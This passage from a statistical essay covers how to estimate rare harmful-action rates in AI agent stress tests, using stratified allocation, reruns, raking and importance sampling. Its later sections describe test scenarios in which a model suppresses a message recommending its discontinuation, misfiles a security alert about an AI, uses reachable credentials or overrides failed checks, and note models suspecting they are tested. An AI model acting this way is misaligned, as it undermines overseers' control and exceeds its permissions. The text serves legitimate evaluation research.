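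*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for how much the variance increases when the allocation departs from Neyman's rule. If $a_h$ is the share of episodes stratum $h$ receives and $a_h^*$ its share under Neyman's rule, the variance is $\sum_h (a_h^*)^2/a_h$ times the minimum. The table applies this to four ways of dividing 1,000 episodes among the strata, with the same guess for A. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on A's contribution if all its episodes are clean.

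| Allocation | A | B | C | Variance relative to minimum | Upper limit from A, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 483 | 454 | 63 | 1.0 | 600 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 1.3 | 870 |
| Stress test | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1.9 | 1,440 |
| Proportional to frequency | 970 | 29 | 1 | 11.3 | 300 |

The stress test's allocation is less wasteful than it looks, since its variance is under twice the minimum. Sampling in proportion to natural frequency has by far the highest variance, because B gets only 29 episodes and C gets one. Choi and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their exam data, where the typical error with 200 checked answers was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman's. Wrong answers were common there and the standard deviations differed less between strata, so stratum size mattered most. The usual advice that proportional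 allocation is a safe default therefore doesn't apply to evaluations of rare harmful actions.

No row of the table brings the limit for A near 49. Neyman's rule minimizes variance under an assumed failure rate and offers no protection if that assumption is wrong. With 483 episodes in A and a true rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 99.5% chance of seeing no failure, which would leave the developer with the limit of 600. I would therefore set the number of episodes in A from the upper limit that the decision requires, and use Neyman's rule only to divide the rest between B and C.

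The allocation also depends a good deal on the guessed failure rate for A. If the guess is 1 in 10,000, A should get 75% of the episodes, and if it is 1 in a million, 23%. A small pilot test is a risky substitute for the guess, because if A has no failures in the pilot, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no further episodes.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated a pool with five strata, in which a model's error rate ran from 2% to 35%, and estimated the overall error rate under several allocation rules. A rule that allocated samples using the variances from a small pilot had between 3.8 and 38 times the squared error of the ideal allocation. Equal allocation, which doesn't use the data, had at most 1.5 times the ideal's squared error. Their own method draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution, so a stratum with little data can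 still draw a high variance and get more samples. It stayed within about 15% of the ideal, but they still advise a minimum quota for every stratum.

Other fixes need care when failures are rare. Liu and colleagues add a constant of 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation so that no stratum gets too few samples. That suits exam questions, but in the coding example the constant would outweigh the real differences (the largest standard deviation is 0.4), and A would get 97% of the episodes, which is almost proportional allocation. Choi and colleagues stabilize their pilot with a pseudo-count, a small number of imaginary results. If the developer added half a failure and half a success to each stratum of the coding test, A's share would be 93%. The imaginary half-failure would determine that share, because 200 episodes without a failure are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 400 from a rate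 of 1 in 100,000.

### More scenarios or more reruns

Evaluators typically write $M$ scenarios for a stratum and run each one $T$ times, because rerunning a scenario takes far less effort than writing a new one. This is two-stage sampling, in which scenarios are sampled first and then runs within each scenario. The analysis so far has instead treated every episode as an independent draw from its stratum.

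Scenarios in the same stratum differ in how often they make the agent fail. Let $\rho_i$ be the failure probability in scenario $i$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of these probabilities across the stratum. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the stratum's estimated failure rate, which in this notation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MT}.$$

Reruns increase $T$, which appears only in the second term. With infinitely many reruns, the evaluator would know the failure rates of these $M$ scenarios perfectly but would still be uncertain about the situations that nobody wrote down. Lynch and colleagues ran one fixed scenario 20 times in their stress test, so $M$ is 1 and the data contain no information about $\tau^2$.

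Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error of the mean was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave only 2.5 points, and the gap grew with further reruns.

To estimate the standard error correctly, the evaluator can treat each scenario's failure rate as a single observation, divide the variance of these rates by the number of scenarios, and take the square root. Suppose the 500 episodes in stratum C were 10 scenarios with 50 runs each, and the agent always failed in two scenarios and never in the other eight. The estimated failure rate is still 20%, but its standard error is 13 percentage points, compared with 1.8 under the pooled formula. If B consisted of 30 scenarios with 10 runs each, and all three failures occurred in one scenario, the standard error of its failure rate would rise from 0.57 to 1 point. With both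 corrections, the coding agent's rate is still 49 per 100,000, but its standard error rises from 17 to 32.

Repeated runs of the same scenario weaken the evidence from stratum A most. If its 200 clean episodes came from 20 scenarios run 10 times each, and the agent either always or never fails in a given scenario, the reruns add no information. Twenty clean scenarios are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, compared with 1.5% for 200 separate ones.

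The usual measure of how much an agent's behavior depends on the scenario is the intraclass correlation, $\rho_I$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. Compared with independent episodes, $T$ runs per scenario multiply the variance of the estimate by $1+(T-1)\rho_I$. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need tools and several steps, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. At those values, 500 episodes from 10 scenarios run 50 times each give about as much precision as 13 to 31 independent episodes.

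For a fixed total number of runs, the second term of the variance does not depend on how the evaluator divides them, so the best plan has as many scenarios as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. A hundred tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. (They also give a simpler formula that divides by the total number of runs, which is the pooling mistake if the aim is to describe tasks outside the benchmark.)

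Some tests, however, have found wide variation between runs of the same scenario. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, this variation exceeded the variation between scenarios on all nine metrics, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario was between roughly zero and 0.31. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of a coding benchmark with one mid-range model. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied, so a single run would have given an unreliable verdict on half of them. But an unreliable verdict on one scenario does little harm to an average over many. Even at a correlation of 0.05, running 10 scenarios 50 times each makes the variance of the average 3.5 times as large as running 500 different scenarios once each.

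All these correlations are for task success. I don't know of a measured correlation for rare harmful actions, and it could easily be higher if a few details of a scenario determine whether the agent misbehaves.

Cost is the legitimate reason for reruns. If writing a scenario costs $c_s$ and running it once costs $c_r$, the standard result for two-stage samples puts the best number of runs at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_I}{\rho_I}}.$$

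The most efficient number of runs per scenario is about seven when a scenario costs 20 times as much as a run and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3. It drops to one or two when a language model writes the scenarios cheaply.

### Weighting a test that nobody stratified

Many existing stress tests did not draw episodes by stratum, but an evaluator can still sort the finished episodes into strata and apply the same weights. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it on a language-model benchmark whose prompts had been rewritten in different personal styles. Some rewrites changed the meaning and had to be discarded. Harder questions lost more rewrites, so the remaining set was too easy. The paper corrected for this by sorting the questions by difficulty and weighting each level back to its original share.

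Post-stratification cannot estimate the failure rate in a stratum with no episodes, and its estimate for a stratum with very few is noisy. Choi and colleagues merge neighboring strata until each has at least 25 items, which is sensible if the merged strata have similar failure rates. The evaluator should also define the strata without looking at which episodes failed. Otherwise, they can easily assign each failure to whatever rare category seems to fit it.

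The same weighting problem arises when the items sampled are pieces of software rather than episodes. One example is agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that users add to an AI agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces, and their scanner flagged 26.1% as containing a security vulnerability. In a sample of 1,218 that they drew to examine categories more closely, the rate was 38.7%.

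Skills with scripts are 11.5% of the population and 40% of the sample, so each gets the weight $0.115/0.40 = 0.29$, and each skill without scripts gets $0.885/0.60 = 1.48$. The sample also took half its skills from each marketplace, while skills.rest has 64.4% of the population and skillsmp.com 35.6%, so the marketplace weights are 1.29 and 0.71. The researchers multiplied each skill's two weights, so a skill from skills.rest with scripts counts as $1.29 \times 0.29 = 0.37$. The reweighted rate was 27.3%, close to the 26.1% for the full collection.

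Multiplication is correct if marketplace and scripts are independent, both in the population and in the sample. If only the sample has that property, the product weights describe an imaginary population with the right share of scripts and the right share of each marketplace, but no connection between them. For two yes-or-no features, the resulting error is

$$d \times (f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00}),$$

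where $d$ is the true share of items with both features minus the product of the two separate shares, and $f_{11}$, for instance, is the failure rate of items with both. So the error needs two things at once: the features must be associated, and one must change the effect of the other. Suppose that 5% of skills on skills.rest and 23% on skillsmp.com had scripts, which would fit the published totals, and that scripts raised the vulnerability rate by 40 points more on skillsmp.com than on skills.rest. The product weights would then give a rate 1.7 points too low.

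The paper has no cross-table of scripts by marketplace, so this condition is untested. The marketplaces had nearly equal numbers of scripts per skill before filtering (about 1.28 and 1.32), which weakly supports the condition, but filtering later removed 93.5% of the scripts.

The agreement between 27.3% and 26.1% is poor evidence that the weights are right. In the full collection, 40.6% of skills with scripts were vulnerable, compared with 24.2% of those without. A sample with 40% scripts, random in other respects, should therefore have a rate of about 30.8%, well below the sample's 38.7%. Marketplace differences could explain the gap only if the rate were roughly 55 percentage points higher on skillsmp.com than on skills.rest, which seems very unlikely. More probably, the sample deliberately included extra skills with rare types of vulnerability. Weights based on scripts and marketplace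 do not correct for this selection on the outcome itself.

Multiplied weights can fail to reproduce the target shares when the features are associated in the sample. Suppose that, out of 100 sampled skills, 10 came from skills.rest with scripts, 40 from skills.rest without, 30 from skillsmp.com with scripts and 20 from skillsmp.com without. The paper doesn't give this breakdown, but these figures match its totals. With multiplied weights, skills.rest makes up 74.6% of the weighted sample instead of 64.4%, and skills with scripts make up 9.2% instead of 11.5%.

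Raking solves this problem. The evaluator scales the weights so that the marketplace shares are right, then scales them again so that the script shares are right. The second step shifts the marketplace shares slightly, so the evaluator repeats both steps until both sets of shares are right. In the example, the final weights are 3.1% for skills.rest skills with scripts, 61.3% for those without, 8.4% for skillsmp.com skills with scripts and 27.2% for those without. Deming and Stephan published the method in 1940. It needs only the separate shares of each feature, which are often all that an agent's developer releases.

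Raking adjusts the sample's totals but keeps whatever association the features have in the sample. If the evaluator designed the sample so that the features are independent, as they usually are in a balanced stress test, raking finishes after one pass and returns exactly the multiplied weights. Raking therefore improves on multiplication only when the sample's association resembles the deployment's. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a favorable case, in which raking matched three demographic features almost perfectly and left about 0.5% to 0.7% of the records in the wrong combinations, compared with 5.2% if all association had been ignored. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that raking can produce extreme weights.

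For two features, a direct count is better than either method. The skills researchers had all 31,132 skills on file and could have counted the four combinations to get four ordinary strata with known $W_h$. A developer with deployment logs can do the same for the most important features, and use raking for the rest when there are too many combinations to fill with test episodes.

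## Likelihood-ratio reweighting: scenarios generated with known probabilities

Stratified weighting requires a short list of situations, with enough test episodes in each to estimate a failure rate. A scenario described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible forms, and no test will cover them all. An evaluator can still reweight such a test if a program sets the features at random and records the probabilities it used. Each episode's weight is then the probability of its scenario in deployment divided by the probability of that scenario in the test, which can be calculated even if no other episode had the same scenario.

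### The estimator and why it is right on average

The generator draws a scenario $s$, the complete list of feature values, with probability $q(s)$. The agent runs once, and the judge records $y = 1$ for a failure and $y = 0$ otherwise. After $n$ episodes the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i)\,y_i, \qquad w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability the program used, whatever share of the test the scenario ended up with.

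To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the expected value of one term. The generator picks $s$ with probability $q(s)$, and the agent then fails with probability $f(s)$, so

$$E[w(s)\,y] = \sum_{s:\,q(s)>0} q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,f(s) = \sum_{s:\,q(s)>0} p(s)\,f(s).$$

The right-hand side is the deployment rate as long as $q(s)$ is above zero wherever $p(s)f(s)$ is, which is called the support condition. Nobody knows $f(s)$ before the test, so in practice the generator should give some probability to every scenario that occurs in deployment. If it skips some, the expected estimate is too low by exactly the amount those scenarios contribute to the deployment rate.

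Suppose that an access error with other credentials within reach occurs in 1% of a coding agent's deployment episodes, an instruction of unclear scope in 5%, and a failed check with an override available in 2%, all independently. The generator includes each with probability 50%. A scenario with all three has the weight

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5}\times\frac{0.05}{0.5}\times\frac{0.02}{0.5} = 0.00008,$$

and a scenario with none has

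$$\frac{0.99}{0.5}\times\frac{0.95}{0.5}\times\frac{0.98}{0.5} \approx 7.4.$$

The table gives invented results for 8,000 episodes, in which each combination happened to come up 1,000 times.

| Features present | Natural frequency | Weight | Failures in 1,000 | Contribution per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 7.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Credentials | 0.93% | 0.074 | 20 | 18.6 |
| Scope | 4.85% | 0.388 | 5 | 24.3 |
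| Override | 1.88% | 0.150 | 10 | 18.8 |
| Credentials, scope | 0.049% | 0.0039 | 80 | 3.9 |
| Credentials, override | 0.019% | 0.0015 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Scope, override | 0.099% | 0.0079 | 40 | 4.0 |
| All three | 0.001% | 0.00008 | 400 | 0.4 |

The raw failure rate is 655 in 8,000 episodes, or 8.2%. The reweighted rate is 72 per 100,000, with a standard error of 13. The 400 failures with all three features present together add 0.4 per 100,000 to the reweighted rate, while the five failures where unclear scope was the only feature present add 24. A single failure in the top row would have added 92, more than doubling the estimate.

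An easy way to check the support condition is to see whether the average weight is close to 1. If the generator always included at least one feature, it would never produce the situation with no features, which makes up 92% of deployment, and the average weight would be about 0.08.

### When the weights are known only up to a constant

Sometimes an evaluator can say that one scenario is ten times as common as another without knowing how common either is. The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes, so any constant factor drops out:

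$$\hat r_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(s_i)}.$$

This estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is slightly biased in a finite test, but the bias vanishes as the test grows. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses this form and notes that it equals the true value in the limit.

That guarantee again depends on support. With the generator that always includes at least one feature, the ordinary estimator would still give about 72 per 100,000 in the coding example, and the self-normalised one would give about 918. The larger figure is correct only for the 7.8% of episodes that have a feature, not for the whole deployment. Dividing by the total weight also removes the warning, because normalised weights always add up to 1.

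### The ideal test distribution

When the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the best test distribution is the one textbooks often give, proportional to $p(s)f(s)$, the natural frequency times the conditional failure rate. Each scenario then appears in the test as often as it appears among deployment failures. Every test episode is a failure with the same weight, $r$, so the estimate has no variance.

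An agent that gets the same scenario twice may fail once and succeed once, and this changes the answer. The variance of the estimate depends on

$$E[w^2 y] = \sum_s \frac{p(s)^2 f(s)}{q(s)},$$

and the $q(s)$ that makes this sum smallest is proportional to $p(s)\sqrt{f(s)}$. The proof, a standard one that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is in the appendix to a DeepMind study by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. For rare failures the result is practically the same as Neyman's rule.

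For the coding example, with the failure rates in the table taken as true, 8,000 episodes would give these standard errors:

| Test distribution | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 30 |
| Each feature at 50% | 13 |
| Proportional to $p f$ | 8.3 |
| Proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$ | 7.8 |

Getting the square root wrong makes little difference here. Nearly half of the ideal test's episodes have an unclear scope and neither of the other two features. Fewer than one in a thousand have all three, compared with one in eight under the 50% design. Stress testers tend to combine every pressure in one scenario, which makes failures easier to observe but gives a poor estimate of the failure rate.

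Both ideal distributions give no episodes to the scenario without any features, because the table has no failures there. An evaluator who used either distribution would be assuming, from 1,000 episodes without a failure, that the agent never fails in a scenario that makes up 92% of the deployment. A defensive mixture avoids this assumption by drawing some episodes at natural frequencies.

Uesato and colleagues also have a neat way of sampling from the skewed distribution. They draw a scenario at its natural frequency, accept it with a probability $a(s)$ that rises with its predicted risk, and run the agent only on accepted scenarios. The test probability is then $q(s) = p(s)a(s)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average acceptance probability, and the weight is

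$$w(s) = \frac{Z}{a(s)}.$$

The natural frequency has cancelled, so the developer of a language-model agent could draw real tasks from its logs, score them with a classifier and keep the risky ones more often, without having to state the probability of any particular task. Estimating $Z$ only requires scoring more tasks, which takes far less compute than running an agent. A bad classifier makes the reweighted estimate less precise but leaves it unbiased, provided that $a(s)$ never reaches zero.

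### Episodes with many steps

So far, the generator has only set the starting conditions of each episode. Many stress tests also change conditions during the episode, for example with a simulated user who grows impatient or a tool that returns more errors than the real one. The weight then has to account for the probabilities at every step of the episode.

Write $h_t$ for the transcript before step $t$, $a_t$ for the agent's action, and $e_t$ for what comes back, such as a tool's output or the user's next message. The probability of a whole episode in deployment is

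$$p(s)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(e_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's probability of taking each action. The test replaces $p$ with $q$ but runs the same agent, so $\pi$ appears in both probabilities and cancels from the ratio:

$$w = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{q(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}.$$

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) derives this for vehicles and robots, where the skewed quantities are disturbances such as a push on a pendulum. Steps that the evaluator leaves at their natural probabilities also cancel. Computing the weight therefore requires only the probabilities of whatever the evaluator skewed, not the agent's own, so the method works on a closed model behind an API. The agent must be the same in the stress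 test and deployment, with the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and the same behavior given the same transcript.

Suppose a real file system returns a permission error on 1% of calls and the test version on 20%. A ten-call episode with two errors gets a weight of $0.05^2 \times 1.2375^8 \approx 0.014$, and one with no errors gets 8.4. A 50-call episode with no errors gets a weight of about 42,000, because 60% of episodes of that length are error-free in deployment but only about one in 70,000 is in testing. Delecki and colleagues point out that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem, which here is the number of skewed steps.

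The practical solution is to skew very few variables. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes driving simulations that draw only a scenario's critical variables from the skewed distribution and the rest from their natural one. For the file system, the evaluator could raise the error rate to 50% on the first call that touches production data and leave all other calls alone. The weight would then be 0.02 if that call failed and 1.98 if it succeeded, however long the episode ran.

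If testers skew the agent instead of its surroundings, the agent's own probabilities no longer cancel out of the likelihood ratio. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* holds the input fixed and alters the model's weights so that it fails more often, which makes the ratio a product over every token the model writes. If the altered model were 1% more likely to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio would be off from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. The method therefore penalizes departures from the original model at each token, and strengthens the penalty when the weights become unstable. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gradually undoes a model's safety fine-tuning until failures are common, then works back to the original rate. For 37 of 41 targets, its estimate came within a factor of three of a direct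 count. But ALE needs the full next-token probabilities of both versions of the model, which an outside tester of a closed model usually can't get. Like the other methods that reweight a model's outputs, both methods estimate $f(s)$, not $p(s)$.

### Auditors that improvise

In Petri, the auditing model writes the simulated user messages and tool outputs as the audit runs. Each message is a random draw, so $q(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ exists in principle, but it is rarely useful.

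The main obstacle is the weight's numerator, the probability that a real user or a real file system would have produced exactly the same text. Nobody has a trustworthy model of that. The denominator is also hard to compute. If the auditor reasons before it writes, the probability of its message is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and the log records only one instance of it. A message of several hundred tokens would also bring back the unstable products described in the last few paragraphs. Testers who rewrite the auditor's instructions after a dull batch, or discard the dull transcripts, change $q$ in ways that no token probability reflects.

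A hybrid design keeps most of the auditor's flexibility. A program draws each scene's features with recorded probabilities and gives them to the auditor as instructions for writing the scene. The weight depends only on the features, so the estimate assumes that the auditor's scenes are about as provocative as real episodes with the same features. Someone also has to check that the auditor followed the instructions, because the recorded probabilities apply to the instructions rather than the finished scenes. If the program specifies the credentials in 50% of scenes and the auditor omits them from a fifth of those, the true $q$ for that feature is 40%.

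### Lane changes and simulated robots

Engineers who test self-driving cars worked out most of this years earlier. Their problem was easier because a few numbers can describe a dangerous moment on the road. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. They estimated natural frequencies from a fleet in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 sedans had sensors that could measure the gap to the car ahead. The sedans recorded 403,581 lane changes, and the team used the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car cutting in, the distance to it, and the time to collision. They fitted a probability distribution to each variable, skewed the distance and time to collision toward dangerous values, and ran a simulated car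 with cruise control and automatic braking. They then weighted each failure by the ratio of the fitted density to the skewed one.

To choose the skew, the team used the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s. It works in rounds:

1. Draw scenarios from the current test distribution and run them.
2. Keep the failures, and weight each by $p/q$.
3. Refit the test distribution to the weighted failures.
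4. Start again with the new distribution.

Step 3 picks, from a chosen family of distributions, the one closest to the distribution of failures in deployment. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the method its name. Zhao and colleagues ran ten rounds. The search mostly shortened the distance for conflicts, in which the car came too close, whereas for crashes it mostly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the automatic brakes.

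Estimating the conflict rate to within 20% (at 80% confidence) took 364 simulated lane changes with the final distribution, compared with about 5,900 at natural frequencies. This 16-fold reduction leaves out the search, which by the paper's description took about 3,000 more lane changes. Including those makes the reduction for conflicts less than twofold. Crashes are so much rarer that plain simulation would have needed about six million lane changes, so for them the search hardly matters.

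The abstract gives a much larger speed-up, of 2,000 to 20,000 times, based on miles driven. For the conflict rate, it compares 45,300 miles of ordinary driving with 16.4 simulated miles. Most of that gain comes from leaving out the 7.6 uneventful miles between lane changes, which a tester could do without skewing the scenario probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues treated distance and time to collision as independent at a given speed because they appeared independent in the data. A year later, in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) instead fitted a joint distribution to all three variables, reasoning that ignoring dependence can bias the result. They estimated about 1.15 crashes per million lane changes.

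For agents, dependence could matter much more. In the coding example, multiplying 1%, 5% and 2% gave one episode in 100,000 with all three features. If real episodes with reachable credentials also tend to have vague instructions and overridable checks, the true frequency might be one in 1,000, and that combination would contribute 40 failures per 100,000 episodes instead of 0.4. The evaluator could correct this without running the agent again, because natural frequencies are used only to compute the weights.

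Uesato and colleagues applied the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent drove a simulated racing car on randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose, with a median failure rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes. They argue that the cross-entropy method would not work well here because it learns from failures, and yes-or-no outcomes don't show which episodes came close to failure. Fitting a useful distribution for the humanoid would have taken well over the 300,000 episodes used to train it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) likewise notes that importance sampling has to find many failures before it can estimate where they occur.

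The failure data came from weaker versions of the same agent, which fell over far more often earlier in training. Those falls had already been recorded, and a neural network learned from them to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. Its predictions supplied the acceptance probabilities described above. The approach assumes that the finished agent fails from similar starting conditions to its earlier versions.

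| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, natural frequencies | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, natural frequencies | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

The search rows are medians over five agents. "Estimate" means landing within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Guidance sped up the search for a single failure by a factor of 198 for the car and about 3,100 for the humanoid, but it sped up estimation by factors of only 14 and 34. Estimation gains less because it has to sample every kind of failure that contributes to the rate, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind. The speed at which a developer's red team finds problems is therefore a poor guide to how fast it could measure how often they occur.

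### Math problems and the cross-entropy method

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied importance sampling over inputs to a simple rare event, in which the model's top choice after a random string of tokens is a particular token.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to a scenario generator. It turns the names and numbers in grade-school math problems into parameters, which gives nine templates with about 100,000 versions each. In one, the task is to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The paper tests three small models on these problems: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Failures were very concentrated. On the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

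The cross-entropy method needs this kind of concentration. Kim and colleagues give each parameter its own table of probabilities, uniform at first. After each round, they set the new probability of a value to its weighted share of the failures, blended with the old probability so that chance results from one round can't dominate. With failure rates between about 0.01% and a few percent, and up to 100,000 problems per round that each take little compute, the method gets enough failures to learn from. The humanoid's failures were rarer, and each episode took much more compute.

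In the headline result, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Each answer was a majority vote over 16 attempts, which Kim and colleagues count as one inference. With a vote over four attempts, and the same template and settings, the reduction was 1.06-fold, or practically nothing. Voting filters out random errors and leaves those that the input causes. Most of the other reductions were between one- and fivefold, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may do less well without voting. An agent that deletes a database does so in one run, with no vote, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

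Kim and colleagues give $p(s)f(s)$ as the variance-minimizing distribution. This holds exactly only if the problem determines the outcome, which is nearly true for a vote over 16 attempts but not for a single attempt.

Their estimates are failure rates for a uniform target, in which every version of a template is equally likely. On one template, the rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen. The uniform target is fair for comparing the three models, but no population of users sends math problems in those proportions. If real questions contained the fraction 2/7 ten times as often as the template does, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem would be several times higher. Replacing the uniform $p(s)$ with measured frequencies would require changing the weights and perhaps drawing more samples for parameter values that real users favor.

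### Twelve randomized factors

The UK AI Security Institute ran the largest test discussed here of agents in scenarios with declared probabilities. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 environments in which a model can do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts Slack messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can misfile a security alert about an AI. A program varied 12 factors independently, except in a few cases where a factor made no sense in an environment. Some factors concern the model's incentives, such as a conflict between its goals and the company's, or a threat to replace it. Others, such as the date, shouldn't affect its behavior. The team ran 628,653 episodes across 23 models, and a judge found unsanctioned behavior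 in 21% of them.

The paper lists the probability of every value of every factor. Goal conflict and some kind of threat were each present in 75% of draws, an explicit goal in the system prompt in 89%, and human oversight in 25%. The team chose these probabilities to make unsanctioned behavior more common. They wanted to know how much each factor changes behavior, not how often the behavior occurs in deployment, so they never reweighted to natural frequencies, although they did reweight so that each model counted equally and variants of the same environment didn't dominate. The design probabilities and transcripts are public, so anyone with natural frequencies for the 12 factors could compute likelihood ratios.

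The result would be unreliable. Suppose most real episodes have no goal conflict, no threat and no explicit goal. The test drew that combination with probability $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.11$, or about 0.7%, which gives roughly 4,300 episodes, or 17 for each pairing of a model with an environment. These three factors alone could give each of these episodes a weight of up to 145.

A regression can fill in for the missing episodes. Järviniemi and colleagues fit

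$$\hat f(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-b - c_1(s) - \dots - c_{12}(s)\right)},$$

where $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and $c_i(s)$ is the effect of factor $i$ on the log-odds of unsanctioned behavior. An evaluator could predict $\hat f(s)$ for every combination of factors and average the predictions over natural frequencies:

$$\hat r_{\text{model}} = \sum_s p(s)\,\hat f(s).$$

Epidemiologists call this model-based standardization. The evaluator would draw, say, 100,000 combinations at their natural frequencies, predict a failure probability for each, and take the mean. This requires no further agent runs.

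A small invented example shows what the regression contributes. Take two factors, goal conflict and threat, each present in 75% of test episodes and 1% of deployment episodes, independently. The agent fails in 9.1% of test episodes with both, 2.0% with only a conflict and 0.5% with only a threat. In odds, these are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005. The regression has no interaction terms, so each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The odds with neither must then be $0.02 \times 0.005/0.1 = 0.001$. Averaging over deployment gives 123 failures per 100,000, against a raw rate of 5.6%. (Averaging has to come after prediction. Putting the average deployment episode into the formula gives 105.)

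About 80% of the estimated 123 failures per 100,000 deployment episodes come from episodes with neither factor, and the 0.1% failure rate there is extrapolated from episodes with at least one. In a test of 1,000 episodes, only about 62 would have neither factor, and it would be unsurprising to see no failures among them if the true rate were zero, 0.1% or even 0.5%. Those rates imply 25, 123 and 515 failures per 100,000 in deployment. The regression's standard error would not reflect this range, because the regression assumes that the factors do not interact.

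Applied to the institute's data, standardization would rest on several such assumptions. The evidence that the regression has the right form is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues reran selected scenarios 29 more times each to estimate how much of the behavior could be predicted from the scenario at all. A larger regression, with extra factors specific to each environment, captured about half of that predictable part on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. There is no reason to expect the omitted details to have the same distribution in deployment as in the test, so leaving them out could distort the estimate. For models with no recorded failures in an environment, such as GPT-5 in ten of the 11, the baseline $b$ would depend heavily on the team's prior, which centers on a failure rate of about 5%.

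The environments are a harder problem. Each has its own baseline, so estimating a deployment rate would require knowing what share of real episodes resembles each one. But real work is not a mixture of 11 scenes that researchers revised until models misbehaved. Revising a test this way also risks circular analysis. The researchers say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings, and some Claude models showed signs of suspecting they were being tested.

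Recorded probabilities do at least allow a correction for a bad regression. The evaluator fits it on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute

$$\hat r = \sum_s p(s)\,\hat f(s) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i)\left(y_i - \hat f(s_i)\right).$$

The second term is the weighted average of the regression's errors, and its expected value is the gap between the standardized rate and the true one. The sum is therefore unbiased however poor the regression is, under the same support condition as before. If the predictions are good, the errors are small and the estimate is more precise than one from weighting alone. For scenarios like the institute's, though, the correction for ordinary work would come mostly from the same 17 or so episodes per model and environment.

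## When a few heavily weighted episodes decide the result

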